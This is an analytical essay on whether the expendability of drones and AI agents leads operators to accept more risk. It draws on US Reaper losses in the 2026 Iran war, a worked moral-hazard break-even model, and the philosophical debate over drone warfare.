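# Whether the Expendability of AI Systems Changes How Much Risk Their Operators Accept

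## What expendability means and how it could change the risk an operator accepts

Armies, companies and private users increasingly use machines for work that once needed a person on site. When a drone or robot fails, no crew dies with it, and the operator (the person or organisation that decides to deploy the system and sets the limits on its use) can often replace it. The same holds for an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account. Operators may accept more risk when losing a system matters less to them. That extra risk may be a sensible use of machines, or it may fall on people who had no say in it.

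American losses in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, illustrate the difference between sending a crew and sending a machine. On 3 April a missile hit an F-15E fighter over Iran, and its two crew ejected into the Zagros Mountains. *Air Force colonel recounts 'Dude 44' rescue that put almost 100 troops* (Slayton, 2026) reports that rescuing them took three days and put almost 100 US troops on Iranian soil. US forces also lost an A-10 attack plane in the rescue and destroyed two of their own transport aircraft and four of their own small helicopters, according to *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026). *US lost roughly 25% of its MQ-9 Reaper drones in Iran war* (Waje, 2026) reports that by mid-August the United States had also lost at least 45 Reapers, about a quarter of the fleet, at a possible cost of more than $1.3 billion. Reapers are large armed surveillance drones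 that pilots fly remotely, so these losses left no crews to rescue. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*, General Kenneth Wilsbach, the head of the Air Force, praised the Reaper's usefulness and added that such flights "don't put our folks at risk".

### Expendable and attritable systems

A system is expendable when its operator considers losing it so minor that the possibility hardly affects the decision to deploy it. Expendability therefore depends on who is deciding and what else they stand to lose. An air force may regard a $4 million drone as expendable, while losing the same drone may ruin a survey company.

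Military writers use the word more narrowly. *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems Conceptualization and Key Players* (2024), from the US defence research centre DSIAC, describes a spectrum from expendable systems, which the user intends to lose, to crewed aircraft, which the user plans to get back. "Attritable" systems lie between them. The military intends to reuse them, but they are cheap enough that it plans for some losses.

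Removing the crew makes the loss of an aircraft less serious, but it does not by itself make the aircraft attritable. European Security & Defence's *Attritable Aircraft* (2021) gives the example of Taranis, a British concept for a high-performance combat drone, whose loss would be as serious as that of a crewed plane, apart from the loss of the crew. The same article cites a 2020 forecast that attritable aircraft would cost between $2 million and $20 million each. The last Reapers fall within that range, at about $16 million each according to ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). Waje's total implies nearly twice as much per drone, so the price depends on what is counted. But the Air Force cannot simply order more, because the manufacturer closed the production line in 2025. In May, Lieutenant General David Tabor told the Senate he was "concerned" about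 the losses, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. By September, another general was telling reporters that the force needed a "more attritable" mix of aircraft, according to the defence publisher Janes.

Giordano and Bitterman (2026), in *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems*, point out that no US statute, regulation or formal policy defines "attritable", although major drone programmes depend on the idea. They would apply the word to systems whose loss is acceptable because industry can replace them as fast as combat uses them up. Their scale has seven levels, from "fully expendable" to national assets whose loss a country could not accept. They also count losses that the purchase price leaves out, such as what an enemy learns from a captured drone's sensors and software. They suspect that leaders will commit a weapon more readily the more disposable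 it appears, though they argue for this without measuring it.

### Moral hazard and risk compensation

Moral hazard means taking more risk than one otherwise would because someone else bears part of any loss. Insurers had long used the term for policyholders who grow careless once they have cover. Kenneth Arrow brought it into mainstream economics in 1963, in a paper on medical care which observed that insurance increases the demand for treatment. Five years later, Mark Pauly argued that this is not a moral failing, because a patient who pays a fraction of the bill and asks for more treatment is responding sensibly to a low price. Likewise, an operator that pays a fraction of the damage can take too much risk without being callous or careless. Insurers respond with deductibles, which leave the policyholder to pay part of each loss.

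Risk compensation occurs when people take less care because they feel safer, even when they would still bear the consequences of failure. The classic study, published by Sam Peltzman in 1975, examined the safety equipment that US regulators had required in new cars. Peltzman argued that better-protected drivers drove more aggressively, and that this cancelled the expected fall in road deaths. Some of the data pointed to fewer deaths among people inside cars and more among pedestrians, so even this textbook case involved some moral hazard. Later researchers have disputed how large the effect was.

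Writers on machines often treat moral hazard and risk compensation as the same thing. In *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, the NASA engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner use "moral hazard" for both. One of their categories covers owners who introduce an autonomous system without accepting full responsibility for its failures, which they think liability rules can often address. The other covers people who come to trust a machine and take more chances around it, such as a pedestrian who steps in front of self-driving cars because they always brake. This is risk compensation, because the pedestrian is the one who could be hurt. The engineers describe their paper as speculative, and it offers examples rather than data.

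Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, stretch the term "moral hazard" in another direction. They take up John Kaag and Sarah Kreps's argument that drones tempt states into wars in which the harm falls on foreign populations, but they define a moral hazard as a temptation to take greater risks because little would be lost if they failed. By that definition, a fire brigade that sends a robot into a collapsing building where it would never send a firefighter has a moral hazard problem, even though nobody outside the brigade loses anything.

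### A break-even model

Suppose a deployment brings the operator a benefit B, and fails with probability p. A failure costs the operator L, the value of its own system and crew. It also costs third parties H, where a third party is anyone harmed by the failure who neither decided on the deployment nor gains from it. The operator ends up paying a share s of H, through compensation, fines or lost reputation. Its expected gain is then

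B − p(L + sH)

and deploying pays as long as

p < B / (L + sH).

The right-hand side is the operator's break-even failure probability. Counting everyone's losses, the limit is

p < B / (L + H).

The two limits differ only in s. If the operator paid for all the harm it caused, s would be 1 and the two limits would be equal.

In this invented example, the benefit is $3 million, the harm to third parties is $10 million, and the operator bears a tenth of that harm. The crewed aircraft resembles the MC-12W, a surveillance plane that Air Force Special Operations Command lists at $17 million with a crew of four. *MC-12W Liberty*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the plane left service in August 2025. If each crew member is valued at $10 million, L is $57 million. The alternative is a drone that costs $4 million. The last row of the table has an AI agent that the operator can copy at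 will.

| System | Operator's own loss (L) | Operator's limit | Limit counting everyone | Operator's limit ÷ everyone's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | $57m | 5.2% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Drone | $4m | 60% | 21% | 2.8 |
| Copied AI agent | near $0 | over 100% | 30% | 10 |

With a crew aboard, the operator's limit is close to the social limit. Without a crew, the social limit rises to 21%. That rise is justified because no lives are aboard and the airframe is cheaper, so missions that were too dangerous become worth flying. But the operator's own limit rises to 60%, and the increase from 21% to 60% is moral hazard in the strict sense. On a mission with a 40% chance of failure, for example, the operator expects to gain $1 million and third parties expect to lose $3.6 million that nobody will repay, for a combined expected loss of $2.6 million. Under Walsh and Schulzke's looser definition,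 the whole increase from 5.2% to 60% would count as moral hazard, including the justified rise to 21%.

"Justified" here means only that total gains exceed total losses. At a 15% chance of failure, the drone flight's expected gains exceed its expected losses by $0.9 million, but third parties still expect to lose $1.35 million without compensation. If a crewed aircraft had been the only option, the operator would not have flown and third parties would have lost nothing. Someone who lives under the flight path can reasonably ask why their losses should be weighed against the operator's gains at all.

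The last column of the table is one limit divided by the other, or (L + H) / (L + sH). When L is much larger than H, the ratio is close to 1. As L approaches zero, the ratio rises towards 1/s, which is ten in this example. So the operator's fear for its own crew and equipment had also been protecting third parties, though unintentionally. A commander who refuses to risk four people on a one-in-ten chance of a crash also spares the village below that chance. Once there is no crew to risk, the village loses this protection, even though a crash would do it just as much harm and the law would treat the damage the same way.

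An AI agent is the extreme case. If one copy fails at its task, the operator can discard it and start another, which takes some computing time. With L near zero, the operator's limit is 300%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so no chance of failure deters the operator, even though the social limit is 30%.

The 300% figure assumes that the operator receives the benefit even if the deployment fails. If failure instead forfeits the benefit, B is added to the other losses in the denominator, and the operator's limits become 4.9% for the crewed aircraft, 38% for the drone and 75% for the agent, against social limits of 4.3%, 18% and 23%. The agent's operator can now be deterred, but the gap between the two limits still widens as L falls.

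The same arithmetic applies to precautions. A precaution that cuts the chance of failure by one percentage point is worth $580,000 to the operator of the crewed aircraft, $50,000 to the operator of the drone and $10,000 to the operator of the agent. If we count everyone's losses, those values rise to $670,000, $140,000 and $100,000. An operator with little of its own at stake will therefore tend to skimp on testing and supervision as well as deploy too readily.

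Two of the model's inputs need caution. The first is L. Ten million dollars per crew member looks low compared with what the United States spent and risked to recover two people in April, so the crewed limit is probably lower than 5.2%. The second is the drone's cost, which can be far more than $4 million. For a $16 million Reaper, the operator's limit is 18% and the social limit is 12%, a much narrower gap. If the model is roughly right, evidence from large military drones should understate the effect of expendability when a system costs almost nothing.

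The other is the assumption that a crewed and an uncrewed system fail equally often and do equal damage. Waje reports that some of the lost Reapers crashed because their communication link failed. An aircraft with its pilot aboard does not need such a link to stay in the air. But Walsh and Schulzke note that drones carry lighter weapons than crewed strike aircraft and can circle for hours until bystanders have moved off, which would lower H.

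### Four changes that look alike

Suppose an operator starts sending machines on more dangerous jobs, loses more of them, and does not seem to mind. This behavior has at least four possible explanations.

Sending uncrewed systems on dangerous missions could be a sensible substitution of machines for people. Bickerton reports that an uncrewed boat picked up an American F-16 pilot who had ejected off Oman on 4 December 2026, and that the same type of boat had collected a helicopter crew in June, so nobody had to sail into those waters to fetch them. In *America's Drone Fleet*, Urban (2026) sees the F-15E rescue as a turning point, after which US commanders relied more on long-range munitions and uncrewed systems. This is one analyst's interpretation, but it matches what the model predicts when the consequences of losing a crew are vivid in commanders' minds.

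Moral hazard could explain why an operator accepts more risk with expendable AI systems. If the operator would still go ahead when it had to pay for all the harm to third parties, the deployment is substitution, however many machines it loses. Otherwise, the operator is taking the risk only because other people bear some of the harm.

An operator's greater risk-taking could be due to risk compensation, in which people who feel safe become less attentive and don't notice that the chance of failure is rising. This can happen even if the machine is expensive and no third party is involved. Making these operators pay for more of the damage may do little good, since they don't expect any. Better information about how the system fails is more likely to help.

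People may also use a tool more because it is cheap. Giordano and Bitterman put Ukraine's consumption of small drones at more than 10,000 a month, and they use $35,000 as the unit cost of an attack drone that US forces have used against Iranian targets. An operator that can afford a thousand flights where it once afforded ten may take as much care over each flight as before, but total harm can still grow a hundredfold. Someone looking only at the totals could easily and wrongly conclude that the operator's attitude to risk had changed.

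The Reaper losses show how hard it is for an outsider to distinguish moral hazard from a greater willingness to lose aircraft that carry no crew. The 45 wrecks are evidence that American commanders accepted a higher loss rate than they would have with crews aboard. But the US government, which operated the aircraft, also bore the cost of losing them. To find moral hazard, one would have to look at what happened to people on the ground, at sea or in other aircraft, and at who paid for it.

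### Where the views part

Some writers hold that expendable machines make operators too willing to take risks. Others hold that a machine ought to take any risk it can spare a person. Both camps could accept the model above. Part of their quarrel is moral, about whether a gain to the operator and its crew can make up for a loss to strangers. Much of the rest concerns matters of fact:

- **Whether operators respond to cheap losses at all.** The model assumes that they do, but a commander or a voter may care more about whether a mission is worthwhile than about what it could cost.
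- **What follows the loss of a machine.** If governments shrug off a lost drone where they would have avenged a crew, expendability could make some confrontations less dangerous for everyone nearby.
- **Who bears the added harm.** If machines fail in empty desert, H is small and most of the extra risk is harmless to others. If they fail over towns, or inside other people's computer systems, it isn't.
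- **Whether cheapness is the cause.** People may take chances with machines because they trust them too much, in which case raising the price of failure would miss the point.
- **How far evidence about drones carries over to AI agents**, where the operator has next to nothing of its own to lose.
- **Whether liability and insurance can take over the work that fear for the crew used to do.** In the worked example they would have a long way to go. To bring the drone's operator as close to the social limit as the crewed aircraft's operator was, its share of third-party harm would have to rise from a tenth to about four fifths.

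## The view that expendable machines make operators too willing to take risks

Most writers who hold this view formed it while watching the American drone campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The magazine Providence (2016) quotes Daniel Haulman, a US Air Force historian, as saying, "More willing to lose is more willing to use." The same article observes that Barack Obama used armed drones in ways he had not used crewed aircraft, and arguably never would have. Nearly all these writers focus on the absence of a crew and say little about the price of the airframe, so they address only part of what an operator stands to lose.

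In *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (Cato Unbound, 2012), the peace researcher David Cortright worried that having drones available might weaken the moral and political constraints on using force at all. People who hold this view do not object to making troops safer, a point Cortright had to clarify for his critics.

### Kaag and Kreps's argument

The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps gave the argument its best-known form in a New York Times essay. Kaag and Kreps (2012), in *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, begin with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, murders the king and takes the throne. Gyges runs almost no risk, and they fear that people will mistake the ease of such a killing for a justification of it. Their argument about drones runs roughly as follows:

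1. A drone strike puts none of the attacker's own people in danger.
2. Deaths among those people are what usually turn voters against a war, and leaders know it.
3. With few such deaths, leaders meet little opposition at home and can carry on a campaign indefinitely.
4. Leaders therefore use force in cases where they would otherwise have held back.
5. The people who still die are mostly foreigners, in numbers that grow too slowly to attract much press attention.

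Kaag and Kreps call this a moral hazard, and they mean it in the strict sense.

They also give an example in which a legal check failed along with the political one. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits how long a president can keep US forces in hostilities without Congress's approval. When critics asked why continued American strikes did not violate it, the Obama administration replied that the strikes involved no US ground troops and no serious threat of US casualties. On that reading, the law does not limit an operation that puts no Americans at risk, even if voters oppose it.

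They also worry about precision, noting that a skilled dentist can painlessly remove the wrong tooth. In a passage that Foreign Policy In Focus quotes, they suggest that accurate weapons may make officials lax about whom to target, because terms such as "enemy combatant" remain vague however exact the missile is. This is closer to risk compensation, since trust in the weapon makes the officials careless.

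Kreps returned to the subject in 2021, after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. In Good Authority, she and Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, concede that nobody can prove that drones lower the threshold for conflict, but they offer circumstantial evidence for the claim. US officials said between 2011 and 2013 that they would rather capture terrorists than kill them, yet in those years US forces tried to capture high-profile terrorists only three times and carried out 200 drone strikes, which killed an estimated 1,000 people, 86 of them civilians.

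These figures show that officials preferred strikes to raids, but not that they would have left the targets alone without drones. Capture also created a political problem, because someone had to decide where to hold the prisoners. The Kabul strike came three days after a bombing killed 13 American service members at the airport, and commanders hurried because they feared another attack on their troops. That fear made them less careful with Afghan lives, which is the reverse of what Kaag and Kreps describe.

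The legal scholar Joshua Andresen concludes in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table* (2016) that most U.S. drone strikes outside areas of active hostilities would not have happened without drones. He cites an official count of more than 450 such strikes after Obama took office, and finds it unimaginable that the government could have secretly carried out as many commando raids or cruise-missile attacks. A Tomahawk cruise missile typically carries a 1,000-pound warhead, while a drone's Hellfire missile carries one of about 20 pounds. Firing Tomahawks into towns would almost certainly have been illegal, or at least politically impossible.

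If he is right, though, the lack of a crew cannot be the whole explanation. Cruise missiles have no crew either, and their users always expect to lose them, yet they never became a routine way of killing individuals. Drones added small warheads, the ability to watch a target for a day at a time, and secrecy.

### Voters who pay little for war

Kaag and Kreps's claim about voters goes back to Immanuel Kant, who expected citizens to refuse wars whose burdens they would bear themselves. In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), Jonathan Caverley examines what happens when the typical citizen bears very little of the burden.

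A capital-intensive army relies more on equipment than on large numbers of soldiers, so it spends relatively more money and loses fewer lives in its wars. Where incomes are unequal and richer people pay most of the tax, a middle-income voter pays less than the average share of that money but gets the same security as everyone else. Suppose a war costs $1 billion in a country of 100 million adults, or $10 each on average, and is worth $6 to each of them. The country loses $400 million overall, but a middle-income voter who pays only $4 in tax toward the war gains $2 and supports it. This is moral hazard among fellow citizens, and the example doesn't yet include any harm to foreigners.

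Caverley supports the theory with statistical analyses of public opinion and international aggression, and with three historical cases: late Victorian Britain, the American war in Vietnam, and Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon. He argues that American civilian leaders kept relying on heavy firepower in Vietnam, even though it was poorly suited to counterinsurgency, because voters would rather spend money than lose soldiers. The cases make the mechanism plausible, but they are weak evidence about expendable machines. Some 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam, so a capital-intensive war can still kill many soldiers. Unequal democracies also differ from equal ones in many ways besides who pays for the army.

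Unlike Kaag and Kreps, Caverley considers how voters respond to money as well as deaths. In his theory, a cheaper drone should win more support for a war than an expensive one, even though neither carries a crew.

Walsh and Schulzke connect drones to a standard theory in which states bargain to avoid the costs of fighting. If one state has a 60% chance of seizing a disputed territory, and war would cost each side a fifth of the territory's value, the stronger state will accept any deal that gives it more than 40%, and its rival will concede up to 80%. If drones cut the stronger state's cost to a twentieth, it will hold out for more than 55%, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 40 points to 25. Both sides would still prefer any deal in that range to war, but they are more likely to fail to find one. Walsh and Schulzke also expect drones to impose higher costs on the other side,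 which by the same arithmetic would widen the range again. The theory also fits poorly where the United States does not want to bargain, as with al-Qaeda.

They also report research showing that Americans will accept casualties when they think important interests are at stake. This weakens the claim that casualties are what restrains voters. Survey experimenters have since tested that claim directly.

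### Moving the risk to civilians

The sociologist Martin Shaw made a related argument before armed drones were common. Shaw (2004), in *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq*, describes a Western way of war that moves danger away from Western soldiers. Local allies do much of the ground fighting, and aircraft bomb from heights where the enemy can't reach them. Planners know that errors from such heights will kill civilians, usually a few at a time. Governments manage the news coverage so that these deaths do not cost them support. Shaw collected rough estimates of the results:

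| War | Western combat deaths | Civilian deaths from Western attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | 250 | 3,500 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | 500 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | 3,750–9,900 |

The table leaves out indirect deaths, such as the 60,000 or more that Shaw's sources attribute to wrecked infrastructure after the Gulf War. Shaw thinks governments accept indirect deaths more easily because it is harder to establish who is responsible for them.

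Shaw adds to Kaag and Kreps a claim about how an army fights once a war has begun. He has to assume that making soldiers safer makes civilians less safe, and that commanders choose to protect the soldiers. The ratios in the table alone do not establish this, because a ground invasion with many more Western deaths might also have killed more civilians. Another difficulty is that Shaw treats a society's aversion to losing soldiers as more or less fixed, while the sociologist Yagil Levy argues in *Whose Life Is Worth More?* that the ranking of whose lives to protect can change even during a single deployment.

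The wars Shaw describes were fought mainly by people in aircraft and tanks, so armies can transfer risk to civilians without expendable machines. Drones might reverse that transfer. The pilot of a crewed aircraft has to choose between flying low to see clearly and flying high to stay safe, but a drone's pilot can fly it low without being in danger. The argument therefore counts against drones only if operators don't use the extra safety to take more care.

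### Killing without risk

Some writers think one-sided killing is wrong or doubtful even if it never becomes more frequent. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal philosopher Paul Kahn asks why soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong personally. He answers that each side puts the other at risk, so each fights in self-defence. An army that faces no danger loses this justification and must justify its killings more as a police force would, by showing what the particular target has done or is about to do. Kahn also feared that an enemy that could not reach any soldiers would turn to terrorism against civilians.

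The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou goes further in *A Theory of the Drone*. He compares drone warfare to a manhunt, in which one side only kills and the other can only flee or die. He argues that this is no longer combat and that the ethics of combat cannot justify it.

Both arguments assume that killing in war is permissible only because the risk is mutual. Many just war theorists reject this premise and hold that permissibility depends on whether the target is liable to attack. Defenders of drones add, as Andresen reports, that cruise missiles and high-altitude bombers raised the same problem years earlier. Counting strikes or casualties could not settle this dispute. Even an operator who chose missions with perfect prudence could face an objection from Kahn or Chamayou.

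### Force short of war

In *The Implications of Drones on the Just War Tradition* (2011), Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun think drones may make large wars rarer and small attacks more common. They accept that a strike on a few militants can let a government avoid an invasion. Just war theory holds that a state should go to war only as a last resort, but because such a strike seems to fall short of war, leaders may not apply that test to it and may order it without first trying arrest or further surveillance. Brunstetter told The New York Times that drones could become "a default strategy", according to UC Irvine's *The moral case for drones* (2012).

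They also describe a "drone myth", the belief that advanced drones succeed more often and endanger fewer people. Leaders who believe it may accept weaker reasons for attacking. Yet drones still depend on human judgement and often on poor information from the ground. In 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada gave inaccurate reports about an approaching convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, and helicopters then attacked it and killed 23 civilians.

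A later article by Brunstetter and Braun, *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim* (2013), proposes separate rules for limited force. These rules allow limited force for more causes than full-scale war, but they require stricter protection of civilians and forbid attacks that would probably escalate into war. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whom the article discusses, sees no need for a more permissive theory and thinks any political violence should be used only with genuine reluctance.

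Their argument depends on leaders thinking of drone strikes as something other than war. That distinction also makes the overall effect uncertain. A hundred strikes may kill fewer people than an invasion they replace, but if an invasion was never likely, the strikes add to the violence.

### Weapons that need no remote pilot

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that such weapons could make it easier for leaders to go to war and could shift the burden of conflict onto civilians. In 2015, thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter warning that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties on the owner's side and so lower the threshold for going to battle.

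Both arguments work if the alternative is a human soldier, but they are incomplete if the alternative is a Reaper drone. The Reaper's pilot is already safe, so removing the pilot saves no more lives on the operator's side.

Autonomy can remove the other limits on remote warfare. A remotely piloted fleet needs trained crews, so a shortage of people restricts how much it can fly. It also needs a communication link, which an enemy can jam. The crews can refuse an order, report an abuse or suffer from what they see, and Brunstetter and Braun cite reports that drone crews feel stress similar to that of soldiers in combat. If any of these limits has been restraining operators, autonomy will increase the use of force even though it saves no lives on the operator's side.

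Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, suggest that democracies might be especially drawn to unmanned systems because they want to save their soldiers, limit their spending and spare civilians, and these systems seem to offer all three. Political scientists usually cite the same preferences to explain why democracies are peaceful. Sauer and Schörnig warn that unmanned weapons could turn these preferences into reasons to fight.

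Autonomy might also encourage operators to attack stronger enemies. Andresen wrote in 2016 that the Air Force flew Predators and Reapers only in "permissive airspace", because they were too slow to survive against even modest air defences. Commanders have since accepted a much higher risk of losing them, as the Reaper losses over Iran show. Cheap machines that need neither a pilot nor a communications link would make it easier still to attack states that can shoot back, and those states can also escalate.

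### When a lower threshold is a fault

Even if drones make force easier to use, that is bad only if the additional uses are bad. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu point to Rwanda, where fear of American casualties helped keep the Clinton administration from intervening against a genocide, and where a state with drones might have acted.

In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci divides the argument about drones and war into four claims: drones reduce the user's casualties; drones make war more likely; they make it more likely because they reduce casualties; and this need not be bad, since humanitarian interventions are wars too. He accepts the last claim but thinks the question that matters is whether the good interventions outweigh all the other violence that a lower threshold permits.

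In the break-even model's example, removing the crew made missions with a 5.2% to 21% chance of failure worthwhile overall, and these are the kind that Beauchamp and Savulescu have in mind. It made missions with a 21% to 60% chance worthwhile only for the operator, and these are the kind that worry Kaag and Kreps. But the model counts the operator's benefit even if the war's aim is unjust. In that case the benefit should not count in the mission's favour, and no chance of failure is low enough to justify the mission.

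There is some reason to expect the added missions to be worse than average for the operator, because leaders would have carried out the missions they cared most about even without expendable machines. These missions aren't necessarily worse for the world, because states often care little about saving foreigners. The added missions would include rescues like the one that never came in Rwanda, but also strikes on people whom nobody has properly identified.

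Di Nucci's more damaging objection is to the third claim, that avoiding casualties is the cause. In a 2013 speech, Obama defended drone strikes partly by arguing that sending people would make Americans look like an occupying army and might set off an international crisis. Drone strikes are also harder for journalists to cover and avoid some of the usual legal procedures. Any of these factors could make force easier to use even if the attacker cared little about its own losses. Di Nucci adds that drones could even raise those losses by provoking terrorism against the attacker's civilians, though he offers no evidence that they have.

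A speech is weak evidence of motive, as Di Nucci admits, and Obama's reasons partly depend on whether there is a crew, since a captured pilot can turn a failed mission into an international crisis. Still, the objection holds against anyone who infers the cause from the number of strikes. The political scientist Michael Boyle offers a rival explanation that also counts against that inference. In *The legal and ethical implications of drone warfare*, he attributes what was new in the campaign less to the technology than to the administration's claim that it could strike al-Qaeda anywhere in anticipatory self-defence. The timing gives him some support. Brunstetter and Braun put the number of strikes in Pakistan at about 33 in 2008 and 118 in 2010. The United States had been killing people with drones since the early 2000s, so the lack of a crew cannot explain why the number more than tripled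 in those two years.

### What the view predicts

If expendability makes operators too willing to take risks, the evidence should show most of the following:

1. Leaders and voters approve a mission more readily when it needs no crew, even if its aim and its chance of success stay the same.
2. Operators send machines on missions they would otherwise have skipped, as well as on missions that crews used to fly.
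3. Some of the added missions have weaker justifications or rest on poorer information about the target.
4. Total harm to third parties rises, even if each mission does less harm than before.
5. Other ways of attacking without risk, such as bombing from high altitude, have a similar effect. If they don't, something else about drones is responsible, as Di Nucci suspects.
6. Among machines that carry no crew, operators take more chances with the cheaper ones. Kaag and Kreps could do without this prediction, but anyone who wants to apply their argument to expendable systems in general needs it.

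## The view that machines should take risks in place of people

A bomb squad can send a robot to open a suspicious bag. If the bag explodes, the police lose a machine, and hardly anyone complains that having the robot makes the police reckless. Some philosophers and soldiers think the same reasoning applies to armed drones. They think a commander who could send a machine but sends a person wrongs that person.

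### The principle of unnecessary risk

Bradley Strawser gave the argument its standard form in a 2010 article, *Moral Predators*. He had spent eight years on active duty in the US Air Force before he finished his doctorate in philosophy, according to UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes Strawser's "principle of unnecessary risk". It applies when one person orders another to achieve a good goal. Other things being equal, whoever gives the order must choose a means that

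- does not violate the demands of justice,
- does not make the world worse, and
- does not expose the other person to potentially lethal risk, unless that risk helps achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could.

Strawser concluded that a state fighting for a just cause has a duty to use drones, provided their pilots can act as justly from a distance as they could from a cockpit. The duty would lapse if, for example, a drone's camera made it harder to tell combatants from civilians. He did not extend the duty to weapons that choose their own targets, because he thought a human had to be responsible for each killing.

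Olsthoorn describes the opposite extreme, the Kaiten, a torpedo that the Japanese navy fitted with a pilot in the Second World War. The pilot had no chance of surviving, and the navy gained only a little accuracy. The third condition does not clearly forbid this, because the extra accuracy was an advantage that the navy's safer torpedoes lacked, and the wording sets no minimum size for the advantage. Most people would add that the advantage has to be worth a life. The principle would then require someone to weigh gains against losses, much as in the break-even model, and to decide what a pilot, a drone and a slightly more accurate shot are worth.

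The just war theorist Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths and accept some danger to themselves in doing so. A drone pilot in Nevada can't meet the second requirement, but Olsthoorn questions what the danger would achieve. If a drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and see more, sending a crew endangers both the crew and civilians, and the only gain is proof of courage. This argument seems right when the alternative to a drone attack is a crewed one. But Olsthoorn concedes that when the alternative is no attack, the drone adds civilian deaths.

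### Making justified force easier

In *License to Kill*, the essay that opened his 2012 debate on drones, Cortright called any development that makes war look easier or cheaper deeply troubling. Benjamin Wittes and Ritika Singh replied in Brookings' *Drones Are a Challenge — and an Opportunity* that he was objecting to exactly what a commander wants from a weapon, protection for its users and accuracy.

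They reply that if an attack is justified, carrying it out with fewer deaths is an improvement. If it is unjustified, the fault lies in its aim or its victims, and would remain if the attack were difficult. The ease of an attack is therefore not what makes it wrong. According to a defence of drone warfare in Commentary, a government that wanted to stop force becoming "too easy" would have to expose soldiers to avoidable danger purely to deter itself.

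Cortright denied objecting to safer troops, but Wittes replied that, in Cortright's own account, the danger to soldiers restrains leaders. Wittes's reasoning is correct, but Cortright does not need soldiers to die, because other restraints could replace that danger. He had proposed one himself, an international conference to agree on legal standards for drones.

The argument from justified force also applies to only one attack at a time. Officials sometimes mistakenly believe an attack is justified, and they will make that mistake more often if cheap machines let them order more attacks. Although the ease of ordering attacks makes no single attack worse, it can still be a good reason to want stricter approval before each one.

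The two sides also disagreed about what the United States would have done in Pakistan without drones. Wittes thought American involvement would probably have been "messier, greater, and bloodier". Cortright thought there would have been no campaign of strikes, and pointed out that American casualties had ended operations in Lebanon after 1983 and in Somalia a decade later. He also cited a 2011 British defence ministry paper, which said the use of force on a similar scale was unlikely without unmanned aircraft. Neither could prove his case. Another participant, Daniel Goure, noted that the United States had started its wars in Afghanistan and Iraq with only a handful of drones. This shows that leaders do not need drones to go to war, but it is weak evidence about the smaller operations Cortright had in mind.

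Wittes and Singh weaken their own position with the example of Libya. They credit NATO's 2011 intervention with saving many lives, but doubt it would have been politically possible if it had put US forces at serious risk. They therefore concede Cortright's factual claim that low risk makes force more likely, and are left arguing that the extra force is good. Libya is a poor example of that, since the country later fell into civil war. It is also a poor example of the effect of drones, which by Goure's count flew only about 4% of American sorties in the opening operation. Crewed aircraft flew the rest, and Libya's weak defences could not seriously threaten their crews.

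### The victims of inaction

A government that holds back may also leave people to die. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force major general who teaches law at Duke University, makes this argument in *The Moral Hazard of Inaction in War* (2016). The Obama administration's rules for drone strikes required "near certainty" that a strike would kill no civilians, and Dunlap objects that they required no formal estimate of how many civilians would die if the target lived. He cites John Stuart Mill's remark that a person can harm others by inaction as well as by action, and is accountable for both.

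Dunlap calls the problem a moral hazard, and his usage fits the strict definition. An official who blocks a strike avoids the blame for a botched one, while the harm from a wrong refusal falls on whoever the terrorist kills next. The earlier break-even model omits this kind of harm to others because it assigns the whole benefit of acting to the operator. Suppose the drone flight in its example also saved strangers from $5 million of harm. The risk limit that counts everyone's gains and losses would rise from 21% to 57%, almost the operator's own limit of 60%, so an operator that had looked reckless would be taking roughly the right amount of risk.

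Dunlap's example is the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which officials delay a strike on suicide bombers in Nairobi because a girl has set up a bread stall nearby. The audience knows that the bombers are real and about to leave. Real commanders seldom know this much, and those who estimate the danger of waiting are often those who want to strike. The mistaken Kabul strike of 2021 is a warning, because its commanders were thinking hard about what would happen if they did nothing.

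People are sometimes criticised for not carrying out a strike, contrary to Dunlap's claim that this never happens. The 9/11 Commission, for example, examined the occasions in 1998 and 1999 when the Clinton administration considered firing missiles at Osama bin Laden and held off. Dunlap's proposal to estimate the deaths that would result from striking and from not striking is still sensible, so long as someone other than the people proposing the strike checks the figures.

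### Machines that can wait

Soldiers and police officers sometimes kill innocent people because they fear they will be killed if they wait. Ferguson (2025) names the roboticist Ronald Arkin as a leading advocate of the idea that autonomous machines could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers. One of his reasons is that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure instead of shooting first.

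An invented example shows how much this could matter. A guard at a checkpoint sees a car that won't stop. The driver is either a bomber who will kill the guard or just confused. If the guard values a confused driver's life as highly as his own, he should shoot only if the chance of a bomber is above 50%. If he values his own life ten times as highly, he will shoot once that chance passes 9%. If a $50,000 robot takes his place and the confused driver's life is valued at $10 million, shooting to save the robot makes sense only above 99.5%. The operator's fear for its crew protected strangers in the break-even model, but here it endangers them, so using a cheap machine makes them safer.

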